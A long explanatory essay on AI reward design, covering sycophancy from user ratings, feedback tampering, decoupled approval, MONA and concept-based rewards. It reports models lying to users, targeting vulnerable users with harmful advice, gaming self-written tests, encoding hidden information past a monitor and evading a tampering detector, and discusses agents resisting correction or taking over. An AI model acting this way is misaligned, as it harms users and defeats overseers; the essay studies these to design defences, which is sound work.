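The update did well in automated tests before release, but none of the tests used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive response from users. That trial could hardly have caught the problem, because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the new reward was built from, and people who enjoy flattery will rate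 it well in a trial as well as in training.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing and let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when the metrics looked good. It also planned an early testing phase that users could opt into.

The case doesn't show how much the thumbs data contributed, because several things changed at once and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports a more controlled trial, in which real users could leave a "Love" reaction on a message. A model trained moderately to earn these reactions received 9.7% more of them than the original, and one trained aggressively received 28% more. The aggressively trained model also started ending conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because people respond well to a warm goodbye.

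### Learning which users to please

Users differ in what they reward, and a model can learn to tell them apart. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small safety-trained model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from simulated users. In each round, the model talked to these users, another model rated its replies as the user would, and training made the best-rated replies more likely and the worst-rated less likely. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds:

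| Setting | The simulated user | What the model learned to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Therapy | Wants to continue a harmful habit, such as gambling | Encourage the habit |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails | Lie that the booking worked, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the risks |
| Politics | Reveals a political opinion in a question | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

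The booking case depends on a fault that the user can't see, but in the others the model mostly succeeds by telling users what they want to hear.

In these runs, every user rewarded the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy setting so that most users rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were "gameable", meaning they would approve of harmful replies, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It told them apart using clues in the background profile it received for each user. Some profiles described a gullible or dependent person, but the result held even when the profiles did not mention gullibility.

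Suppose a harmful reply earns +1 from a gameable user and −1 from anyone else, and a good reply earns the opposite. If 2% of users are gameable, giving everyone good replies earns an average of 0.96, and giving everyone harmful replies earns −0.96. A model that gives harmful replies only to gameable users earns 1, a small gain of 0.04 that comes entirely from harming the people most at risk.

Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the change. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model's scores were no different from the original's.

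Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They mixed ordinary safety data into each round of training, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying and instead learned to discourage users from booking, which was harder for the filter to detect.

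These experiments show what training does if some users are gameable, but not how many real users are. Williams and colleagues wrote the users' tastes into the simulation, and they admit the advice setting was unrealistic. Simulated users may also be more consistent than real ones, which would make their weaknesses easier to learn. The researchers argue that the 2% result makes the exact share of gameable users less important. They did not test real people because repeated deployment would have been expensive and possibly unethical.

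Paid annotators are harder to target, because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate its answer. Products that remember their users do give the model this kind of information. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of the user before each message, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by 0.3 to 21.4 percentage points, with an average of 7. The researchers did not train the models further, so the result measures only how existing models respond to personal information.

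### How real people respond

In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, 1,604 people either read AI advice about an invented conflict or discussed a real one from their own lives with an AI. They rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use the same AI again. Those who discussed their own conflicts with the sycophantic AI felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

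The comparison in the live experiment was rather extreme, because the researchers instructed one AI to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as morally unacceptable. Some of the difference may therefore come from people's dislike of being condemned.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: an ordinary assistant with no special instructions, an "objective" one told to put accuracy before agreement, and two told to be more or less sycophantic. About 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the four, and another 198 used one for feedback on their emails. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective version was accurate 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6% and the most sycophantic one 8.7%.

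People found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but they did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. User ratings may therefore discourage a model from becoming more candid without rewarding more flattery, although a study with about 50 people per group could easily miss a small difference. The four versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions or in the quality of the final emails.

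A sycophantic model can also mislead people without stating anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models a person who asks for evidence and receives only examples that fit what they already believe. Each example may be true, but a perfectly rational person who took them for a fair sample would become more confident without getting closer to the truth. In an experiment where people tried to work out a hidden rule about numbers, the confidence of those who used an ordinary GPT model rose by an average of 5.4 points over three rounds.

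### Ratings after the fact

The problem may be that people rate responses too early. A user who enjoys bad advice today may regret it next month, so designers could reward long-term satisfaction instead. OpenAI promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily after the GPT-4o rollback.

When people rate advice immediately, they are partly predicting how it will turn out, and the advice itself can distort that prediction. If an assistant falsely tells a shopper that a laptop will run a certain program, she is pleased until she tries it. Liang, Hu and Liu (2025), in *RLHS*, propose simulating the outcome, rather than waiting for it, and showing it to the evaluator before asking for a rating. This reduces the assistant's reward for raising false hopes. They show that this can help even when the simulated outcomes come from the AI's own model of the world, and their method did better than ordinary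 RLHF on three tests of truthfulness and trustworthiness.

The shopper finds out that the program doesn't run, but someone whose assistant advised against apologising to a friend may never learn that an apology would have saved the friendship. In hindsight, people can see what happened after the advice they got, but not what would have happened if the advice had been better.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 people to spend three weeks either regularly discussing personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or using no AI. Throughout the three weeks, people with the sycophantic AI found it more helpful than the neutral group found theirs, and they felt increasingly understood by it. But they were less satisfied with their real social lives than the neutral group (5.51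 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three AIs without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that real conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general. The share was well below average when there were signs that users had acted on the AI's advice or adopted its value judgements. But the researchers often identified those cases by users' expressions of regret, so the low ratings are unsurprising. When users had adopted false beliefs, the share was still above average, probably because many of them had not noticed that the beliefs were false.

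Later ratings are most useful when the user can see the harm by then and connects it with the model's advice. They are also harder to learn from, since one rating after three weeks may reflect a dozen conversations. Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, but the training became unstable and did not produce significantly more harm than training over one or two steps. Better methods could make long-term ratings practical, but those ratings would also reward a model for changing how the user judges it later.

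## Influence over the approver, and approving actions in advance

Feedback tampering means raising reward by changing the evaluator or the channel that carries the evaluator's judgement. An assistant does this when it earns a high rating by changing how the user judges advice.

An assistant that summarises medical studies could raise its reward without improving its summaries. It could tamper with the channel by altering the rating page so that every score appears ten points higher, or tamper with the evaluator by gradually persuading the doctor that cheerful summaries are the accurate ones.

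One way to recognise tampering is to ask how the doctor would have rated the work before the assistant influenced her, using a rating page it had not altered. She would still have liked a flattering summary and missed a hidden mistake, so sycophancy and hidden faults would earn as much reward as they do now, but tampering would earn less. The test does not separate manipulation from teaching, because an assistant can also change a doctor's standards by telling her something true.

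### Editing the reward, or managing the judge

Wireheading is when an agent takes control of its own reward. The term comes from experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains through a wire. In 2018 the alignment researcher Abram Demski distinguished an easy and a hard problem of wireheading. The easy problem is that an agent may edit its own reward function. The hard problem is that it may deceive or manipulate the human whose judgement supplies the reward.

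The learning thermostat illustrates the easy problem. With the room at 65°F and γ at 0.9, heating the room yields a return of 8.1. Suppose the thermostat could instead spend one step rewriting its reward function to give a reward of 1 at any temperature. The return would then be 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, so an agent that ranks plans by the reward it will receive rewrites the function and leaves the room cold. The remedy is to rank plans by applying the present reward function to the future each plan leads to. Under the present function, a room that stays at 65°F scores 0, so the agent turns on the heater.

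The remedy for the hard problem has the same form. The agent ranks plans by the human's current judgement. A doctor might approve of everything the assistant does once it has manipulated her, but she would not approve beforehand of a plan to manipulate her.

This is much harder to build. An agent can run a reward function, which is a program, on millions of imagined plans, but no doctor could review that many. The agent therefore needs a learned model of the human, and Demski saw two difficulties with this. The model's judgments may differ from hers, and it is limited by what she knows, so it can't properly assess a plan she wouldn't understand.

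The remedy for the easy problem may give the agent a reason to resist having its reward function corrected. If designers find a fault in the function and want to fix it, the agent will judge the change by the faulty function.

### Immediate or eventual approval

Byrnes describes a related dilemma in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026). Suppose someone asks a very capable AI for a plan to make superintelligent AI safe, and the AI single-mindedly pursues people's approval. If it seeks immediate approval, it will at best try to please and convince people, whether or not its plan would work. If it seeks eventual approval, it will try to take over the world and brainwash them.

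The evidence for the two halves is very different. Experiments have already shown sycophancy in models that learn from immediate ratings, and Byrnes adds that AI safety experts disagree so often that wrong plans must convince some of them. The brainwashing prediction is an argument about agents far more powerful than any in those experiments, and it applies only if nothing restrains an agent's pursuit of approval. Byrnes hopes to restrain AI by giving it something like the pride people take in being honest, which depends on approval they imagine.

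How far ahead an agent looks determines whether influencing the evaluator is worthwhile. Suppose that an assistant can nag a user into being less critical. The nagging costs one point on today's rating but adds 0.2 points to every later one. The later gains are worth

$$0.2\,(\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = \frac{0.2\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

The gains from later ratings total 0.8 points at γ = 0.8, which is too little to make nagging worthwhile, but 1.8 points at γ = 0.9, which is enough. At γ = 0 the assistant gains nothing from later ratings, but it can still use flattery to raise today's rating.

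### Rewards from the world, tuned by satisfaction

Some researchers hope to use human approval only to steer other rewards. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) predicts that agents will gain superhuman abilities mainly by learning from their own experience. It proposes taking rewards from "grounded" signals, which are measurements of the world such as heart rate, exam results, profit or energy consumption.

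No single measurement covers everything a user might want, so a neural network would choose measurements and combine them into a reward. Its inputs would be the agent's interactions with the user and the environment. For a user who wants to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. For one who wants to learn Spanish, it might be the user's exam results.

Users would also report how satisfied they were, and their reports would be used to fine-tune the network so that it could "identify and correct any misalignment". Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation on two levels, with user feedback as the top-level goal and grounded signals as the lower-level goal. A small amount of human feedback could then direct a lot of learning. They offer this as a sketch of one possible approach.

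In a podcast, Silver applied the idea to a thought experiment about a machine that covers the world in paperclips because someone told it to make as many as possible. He suggested that a system guided by human feedback would change its behavior as soon as the paperclips began to cause distress. He also said that he did not claim to have the answers, and that making such a system safe would take an enormous amount of research.

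In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes replied that if the reward depends on steps recorded by a fitness tracker, an agent could attach the tracker to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise and prevent anyone from switching the agent off. If the reward includes the user's satisfaction, the agent could force the user to report being satisfied.

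Byrnes does not think tuning the mix solves this. As he understands the proposal, which he admits is vague, a small learning system would set the weights on perhaps 100 signals. He calls the set of possible rewards a "100-dimensional snake pit" and argues that if a powerful agent would do something terrible in pursuit of any mix of those signals, a clever way of choosing the mix does not help.

Silver and Byrnes disagree mostly about timing. Silver expects distress to change the reward before much harm has happened. Byrnes accepts that this kind of correction works today, when developers can stop an agent, change its reward and try again. But he expects a sufficiently capable agent to foresee the correction and plan to avoid it, perhaps by hiding what it is doing until nobody can stop it.

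A commenter on the essay objected that an agent in training can't yet coerce anyone. Any clumsy attempt would bring negative feedback, so the agent would learn not to try. The commenter thought goal misgeneralisation was more likely, with the agent learning some complicated proxy for reward that made it behave badly in unfamiliar situations. The commenter's more realistic example of specification gaming was an AI that proposed a convincing safety plan it didn't expect to work.

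Byrnes answered with a chess analogy. A program learns early that losing its queen is bad, but a strong program still discovers when to sacrifice it. He was describing future agents that keep learning throughout their lives and explore a wide range of strategies.

The analogy is only partly convincing. A chess program can harmlessly lose its queen in millions of practice games, while an agent that tries to coerce its users and fails will probably alarm them. But an agent that can predict the results of its plans might not need to practise. The commenter's point is therefore somewhat reassuring about weak agents, but less so about agents that keep learning after they become powerful.

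In another exchange under the essay, a commenter argued that flattery and cheating would limit AI's abilities too, so developers would have to solve the problem anyway. Byrnes suggested that developers could easily avoid it in commercial work by giving people a reward button and telling them not to press it until they are sure they won't regret it. If the task is to earn money, they can wait until the money is in the bank. He thinks this would work until the AI could seize the button. It would not work for AI safety research, where people may never find out that a convincing argument was wrong.

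### Judging one action and taking another

The doctor could avoid some tampering by rating each action before the assistant carries it out. If the assistant proposed to alter the rating page, her low rating would reach the training system while the page still worked. But the assistant would have to wait for her at every step.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to get a similar benefit without the wait. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, a, and asks for approval of the other, k. Training then makes k more or less likely according to the approval it received. The agent may still tamper with the feedback, but training does not credit the action that did the tampering.

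The mathematics is short. Let δ(s, k) be the evaluator's honest approval of action k in state s. Suppose that taking action a adds an average of c(s, a) to whatever score the system records. If the agent is judged on the action it takes, as in ordinary training, the expected policy gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,a) + c(s,a))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big]$$

Actions that inflate the score become more likely. In decoupled approval the expected gradient is

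$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c(s,a))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big]$$

Because a and k are independent, the part that contains the corruption splits into a product:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[c(s,a)\big] \times \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big]$$

The second factor is always zero. Writing the average out as a sum over actions gives

$$\sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(k \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(k \mid s)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

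since the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are. The corruption therefore drops out, and the expected gradient is the one that honest approval would have produced. Individual updates still contain the corruption as noise.

Suppose the doctor gives 1 for writing a summary and 0 for altering the rating page, altering the page adds 10 to the recorded score, and the assistant alters the page 10% of the time. In ordinary training, writing a summary scores 1 and altering the page scores 10, so the assistant learns to alter the page. In decoupled approval, a tenth of all scores are 10 points too high, whichever action the doctor was asked about, so summaries average 2 and altering the page averages 1. Summaries still score one point higher, and this gap would be the same at any rate of tampering.

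### Tampering with blocks

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world where the agent can physically tamper with its own feedback. The distance between two blocks on the floor encodes each score, so an agent that pushes or throws a block changes the score it receives. In the main task, small apples are worth 1 point each, and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the recorded feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

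The approval came from a network that had already learned the task from true rewards. It did nothing to discourage tampering. The results for the main versions were:

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
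| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row is the benchmark. It gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% was presumably accidental. Decoupled approval did no worse than this agent.

Most of the improvement came from looking only one step ahead, as both approval methods do. An agent that got approval for the action it took did not seek out the blocks, but it tampered with them if it came across them while collecting apples. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. In versions that used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action directly, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.

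Penalizing an agent when the detector flags tampering can teach it to tamper undetected. The detector caught every episode of tampering in a test on a separate agent. But the agent that trained against it learned to turn back and forth between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered without setting off the detector in 46% of episodes.

The guarantee depends on two strong assumptions. First, the evaluator must give accurate approval even for actions that the agent never takes and whose results she never sees. Second, the corruption must change the scores of all actions by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues think the second assumption is too strong for many real settings, because some actions could raise only their own scores.

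Suppose that altering the rating page adds 10 points only when the doctor is rating the act of altering it. If the assistant alters the page with probability p, ratings for altering it average 10p, while ratings for summaries average 1. Training therefore discourages tampering when p is below 10% but encourages it when p is above 10%, which raises p further. Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupling can still work if such actions are rare enough at the start, but they leave the proof to later work.

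Persuading the doctor to prefer cheerful summaries resembles this second case, because it raises the scores of cheerful summaries but not plain ones. Decoupled approval therefore works better against a rating page that shows inflated scores than against an evaluator whose preferences have changed.

### Agents that do what the overseer would approve of

Decoupled approval builds on Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for approval-directed agents, which take whichever action their overseer would rate most highly. Such an agent wouldn't lie to its overseer if she would disapprove of the lie, and it wouldn't need a goal of its own.

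In a later version, the agent carries out most of its actions without review. Occasionally, the system instead sends a description of the proposed action to a human, who scores it from −1 to 1. Training maximises the score the agent would get if a human reviewed the action. The human can use other AI systems as assistants, including one that looks for faults in the proposal.

Reviewing a description of an action before it is taken prevents the action from interfering with its own review, but the description can still interfere. Christiano distinguished attacks that the human can recover from, such as a misleading argument that an assistant can rebut, from attacks that she can't, such as a threat or a message that takes over her computer. He did not know how well the scheme would work once AI systems became much more intelligent than their users.

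### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a similar idea into a training method and tested it. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Instead of the full return, a MONA agent maximises

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The agent can still learn to follow a long plan, but only if the overseer can see why each step is useful.

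MONA targets what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent must combine at least two steps to earn undeserved reward, such as altering the rating page and then submitting a poor summary. A MONA agent gets no credit at the first step for what it will earn at the second, so it has no incentive to set up the second step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent has an incentive to influence its current state, reward and approval, but none to influence later ones.

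An agent trained with MONA still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current action. For example, MONA doesn't prevent sycophancy in a single answer. It is meant to turn the hard problem of overseeing an agent that sets up a deception over many steps into the easier one of judging one step at a time.

### Three tests

In each of three experiments, Farquhar and colleagues gave ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA the same feedback, so that only the planning horizon differed.

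The first experiment used a small language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on programming problems. The model wrote ten tests for its own program and then wrote the program. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered, and the reward depended mainly on the share of these tests the program passed. After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning had learned to exploit this. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote programs that did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

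The second experiment used the same model to review loan applications. The model first summarised the application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. The researchers had constructed the data so that the right answer was to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. Income and expenses pointed to the right answer only 70% of the time. With +1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, the best possible average score without using nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

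MONA reached roughly that score. Ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded it, although a monitor that looked for references to nationality penalized each model by less than 0.002 out of 1. The ordinary model had encoded nationality in the tone of its summaries. For a Welsh woman, it described expenses only slightly below income as "a very low debt-to-income ratio". For an English woman with identical finances, it warned that she had very little disposable income. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply and the MONA model's did not.

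The monitor played only a limited role in this. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded references to nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary model still hid the information in its tone. They suggest that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training.

The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 points per step. The designers want only one box in the hole, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. The agent can block the camera with one box, then push both boxes into the hole and score twice. In the reference runs, agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning did this 91.5% of the time. Agents trained with MONA never did, and they behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

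To check whether the short horizon helped only by making the trick harder to discover, the researchers used MONA to train an agent that already blocked the camera every time. The agent stopped blocking the camera and learned the intended behaviour, which shows that MONA had also removed the incentive to block it.

The tests are deliberately simple. The two language tasks have only two steps each, and the programming model had instructions to act as a "bad programmer" so that training had something to improve. The approval in Camera Dropbox came from a policy that already solved the task perfectly. The experiments show that a shorter horizon can remove a known trick, but they don't show how well people could judge the later consequences of actions in a long and unfamiliar task.

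### Approval that depends on results

An overseer might want to see how an action turned out before approving it. Farquhar and colleagues found that this can bring the problem back. In the loan task, they passed each summary to a fixed copy of the model and used the quality of its decision as the approval. The agent quickly learned again to hide nationality in the summary's tone, because the tone swayed the fixed model's decision.

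They therefore recommend that approval depend on whether an action seems good in advance. They rank ways of constructing it, roughly from safest to least safe:

1. The overseer asks whether the action would help her to finish the task herself.
2. She estimates how useful it will be if the agent carries on.
3. She asks a more capable forecaster, such as a prediction market.
4. She finishes the task herself in a simulation and uses the result.
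5. The agent finishes the task in a simulation, and she uses that result.
6. She waits for the real outcome, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

A forecaster can cause problems even without seeing the outcome. In the loan task, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why the forecast was high.

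Approving actions in advance conflicts with the remedy for sycophancy that Liang and colleagues proposed, in which the evaluator judges advice after seeing its simulated outcome. Hindsight can expose advice that only sounded good, but it also rewards an agent for arranging an outcome that looks good. Farquhar and colleagues prefer foresight for very capable systems, combined with other methods to deal with deception in a single step. Hindsight may still be better if the evaluator's main weakness is that she is easy to please and the agent has little power over what she sees later.

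### When a model stands in for the overseer

A practical version of MONA would need a model to predict the overseer's approval, which brings back overoptimisation. A short horizon prevents the agent from setting up later rewards, but the agent can still choose whichever single action the model overrates most.

As more random error was added to the approval in Camera Dropbox, the one-step agent solved the task less reliably, and agents needed a longer horizon to do well. The longer horizon made blocking the camera more attractive. Agents with very noisy approval blocked the camera more than agents with no approval, though agents without approval often failed the task when their horizon was short.

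*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the perfect approval with learned models. One estimated the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, and another estimated the probability that it belonged to the camera trick. The approval was the difference between the two. In the best run, the agent never used the trick, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

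That is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat. Training lasted between 768 and 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. As Heath acknowledges, longer training might teach the agent to do the task or might bring the trick back. The learned models were also simple classifiers, so the result is little evidence of what a large language model could do as overseer.

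### Plans that the overseer does not understand

MONA's main drawback, which TAMER and COACH share, is that it limits the agent to what the overseer understands. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players first took it for a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer would probably have given it low approval, so a MONA agent would not have learned to play it.

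A MONA agent can still surpass its overseer in some ways. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the expected return from following an expert's policy after the current action, the agent does at least as well as the expert. The agent can choose the best next action at every step, even though the approval assumes that the expert will take over afterwards. If the approval instead reflects the best possible policy, the agent behaves optimally, but nobody would have such approval for a task that people don't know how to do well.

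Whether it is worth giving up unfamiliar plans depends on what the agent would otherwise have found. Suppose a familiar plan is worth 1. An unfamiliar plan that scores well is worth 3 if it is as good as it looks, and −10 if it has exploited a fault in the reward. An overseer who can't tell these apart should reject unfamiliar plans if more than 2 in 13 of them, or about 15%, are harmful. In Go, the rules define winning exactly, so none of these plans are harmful and there is no reason to give up Move 37.

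Farquhar and colleagues intended MONA for systems much more capable than those of early 2025, or for cases where even a few disguised failures would be unacceptable. They did not recommend it for the systems of the time, whose mistakes developers could usually detect and correct. Byrnes considers the method too limiting. He notes that Silver and Sutton welcome effective strategies that humans don't understand, while Farquhar's team treats them as a danger. He thinks both views are right. He also thinks, with regret, that really powerful AI will probably need long-term goals.

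If a step is too large, the agent can carry out a whole deception within it. In the programming task, for instance, the model could cheat in one step by writing a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Smaller steps are easier to judge, but a very capable agent may be able to do serious harm even in a short step.

### Does short-sighted training produce short-sighted agents?

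Richard Ngo, a co-author of the decoupled approval paper, argued in his 2020 essay *Arguments against myopic training* that training an agent to maximise only its next score doesn't make the agent think only about the next step. Useful approval has to reflect an action's long-term consequences, so an agent that predicts approval well will probably learn to reason about those consequences too.

In the corridor, for example, an agent that takes whichever step earns more approval walks to the goal, as does an agent that plans ahead for the true reward. Both agents have to work out which way the goal is. Ngo concluded that approval of single steps is harder for people to give and has no major safety benefit.

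Rohin Shah, later the senior author of the MONA paper, agreed that short-sighted training need not produce short-sighted thinking. But he thought a small error in approval was less likely than a small error in an ordinary reward to make a disastrous long-term plan the best one available. With an ordinary reward, the agent will search for any route to the reward, which can include such a plan. With approval, the overseer would have to approve of the steps that lead to the disaster.

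The MONA experiments support Shah on this point, since the same imperfect feedback led to cheating with a long horizon but not with a short one. They do not refute Ngo's claim about how agents think. Farquhar and colleagues accept that their method gives no guarantee. An agent could take the first step of a long deception because that step happened to earn high approval by itself. A language model might also begin training with aims it learned elsewhere, and MONA removes only the incentives that reinforcement learning would add.

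## Rewarding a named concept: what the label picks out

Approval signals, even those given in advance, depend on an evaluator's judgment. With a concept signal, the agent has no evaluator to flatter or mislead, but designers need to know which concept the network has actually learned.

### Smiles as a reward

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, made one of the earliest proposals of this kind in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001). He argued that written laws for robots would fail because laws are ambiguous, and he worried about a "super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He wanted machines to love people instead. Designers would first build simple machines that learned to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then build what these machines learned into a much more intelligent machine as the source of its reward.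 That machine could also learn to predict people's future happiness, and value their health and wealth.

Hibbard warned against reducing all this to average happiness. Suppose nine people have a happiness of 8 and one has a happiness of 2. The average is 7.4, and it rises to 8 if the unhappy person dies. He instead suggested as a model the love of a mother who values each child separately, but gave no formula for it.

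Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, raised a different problem in a draft book chapter in 2006. He asked whether a superintelligence with this reward would fill the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". The image is outlandish, but the argument behind it has five fairly ordinary steps:

1. Designers train the recogniser on examples from everyday life, such as people smiling and frowning.
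2. Many rules fit those examples. "A happy person" is one, and "a mouth with a certain curve" is another.
3. A powerful enough agent can make things unlike any of the examples.
4. Some of those things score higher than happy people do, or score as high for much less material.
5. The agent pursues the score, so it makes those things, even if it knows that its designers meant something else.

In *Re: Two draft papers*, an email to several discussion lists, Hibbard (2006) objected that Yudkowsky had confused his idea with a failed US Army experiment on neural networks. He also argued that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, machines would recognise human expressions better than people do, and that tiny pictures would certainly not fool them.

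He was probably right about tiny pictures, but Yudkowsky's argument needs only one thing the agent could make that outscores a happy person. A recogniser can be excellent on everything people normally see and still overrate something unusual, just as a reward model can be accurate on ordinary comparisons and still overrate five-page summaries. More accurate perception also wouldn't settle some cases. If a drug keeps a person permanently smiling, she has a real human face, but whether she counts as happy depends partly on what happiness is for. Yudkowsky later made a similar point, that people find such distinctions easy because they draw on their own values, which the recogniser would also need to have learned.

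Hibbard also complained that Yudkowsky had criticised an old version of the idea. In 2004 Hibbard had replaced the fixed recogniser with one that keeps learning. One set of processes would learn to recognise humans and their happiness, and would be reinforced when the humans it currently recognised agreed with it. Another set would learn how to act. This lets the recogniser adapt as the world changes, but the humans' agreement is an approval signal, which the agent could influence. The scheme is also circular, because if the recogniser wrongly stops counting someone as human, that person's disagreement no longer helps correct it.

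Richard Loosemore, another AI researcher, disputed the last step of the argument in 2014, using the example of a hypothetical machine that puts everyone on a dopamine drip because it was instructed to make people happy. He argued that a machine clever enough to do this against everyone's will must be very good at using context. It would therefore see that the plan contradicts nearly everything it knows about happiness, including the protests of the people it drugs. In his view, a machine that ignored such large contradictions would make similar mistakes elsewhere and be too incompetent to be a threat.

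Loosemore's argument works only for an agent whose designers have connected what it understands to what it wants. In Hibbard's design, the recogniser computes the reward and is separate from the agent's understanding of happiness, so that understanding doesn't automatically shape the agent's goals. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* describes the general problem with the phrase "the genie knows but doesn't care".

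### Giving value to a concept the agent already has

Byrnes sketched a way to make that connection in 2023. He had in mind a future "brain-like" AI, which learns a model of the world and has a separate value function that judges its thoughts, including its plans. By the time such an agent has seen a lot of human language, its model of the world will contain a concept of "human flourishing", since it needs one to understand people who use the phrase. The plan has three steps:

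1. Train the agent until it has the concept, but stop before it is able and willing to undermine its designers' plans.
2. Find the pattern of activations that represents the concept.
3. Edit the value function so that this pattern has a very high value, and perhaps set the value of everything else to zero.

Byrnes explains the effect by imagining someone who hears her greatest hero say that the moon is wonderful and immediately believes it. She starts gazing at the moon, collects moon-themed cards, volunteers to be an astronaut and is horrified by a villain's plan to blow it up. She doesn't have to learn each reaction separately, because each thought contains the moon, and the moon now has a high value.

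As a simple model, he suggests that the value of a thought is a weighted average of the values of the concepts in it:

$$V(\text{thought}) = \sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here v is the value of a concept and w is its share of the thought. Suppose flourishing has a value of 10 and everything else has a value of 0. If the thought of opening a clinic is 60% flourishing, it has a value of 6. The thought of recharging a battery has no value by itself, but "recharge the battery so that I can run the clinic" might be 30% flourishing, which gives it a value of 3, so the agent plugs itself in. When the thought is of losing something valued, Byrnes suspects that the value function responds instead to the change from present to absent, which would make the thought of flourishing ending strongly negative.

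Strictly, this goes beyond a concept signal, because the edit gives the agent its new motive without the agent first earning any reward. Byrnes has also described a method closer to a concept signal, which rewards the agent in proportion to how strongly each of its thoughts activates the concept. Both methods are internals-based and depend on finding the right concept.

Byrnes thinks the agent wouldn't cheat by convincing itself that "flourishing" is another word for hydrogen, which is plentiful. It would first have to plan the change, and it would judge that plan by its present concept, under which a universe full of hydrogen but without happy people scores badly. The thermostat that judges plans by its present reward function doesn't rewrite that function for much the same reason. Similarly, someone who loves the moon wouldn't try to protect it by taping a paper circle to the ceiling and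 making herself believe that the circle was the moon.

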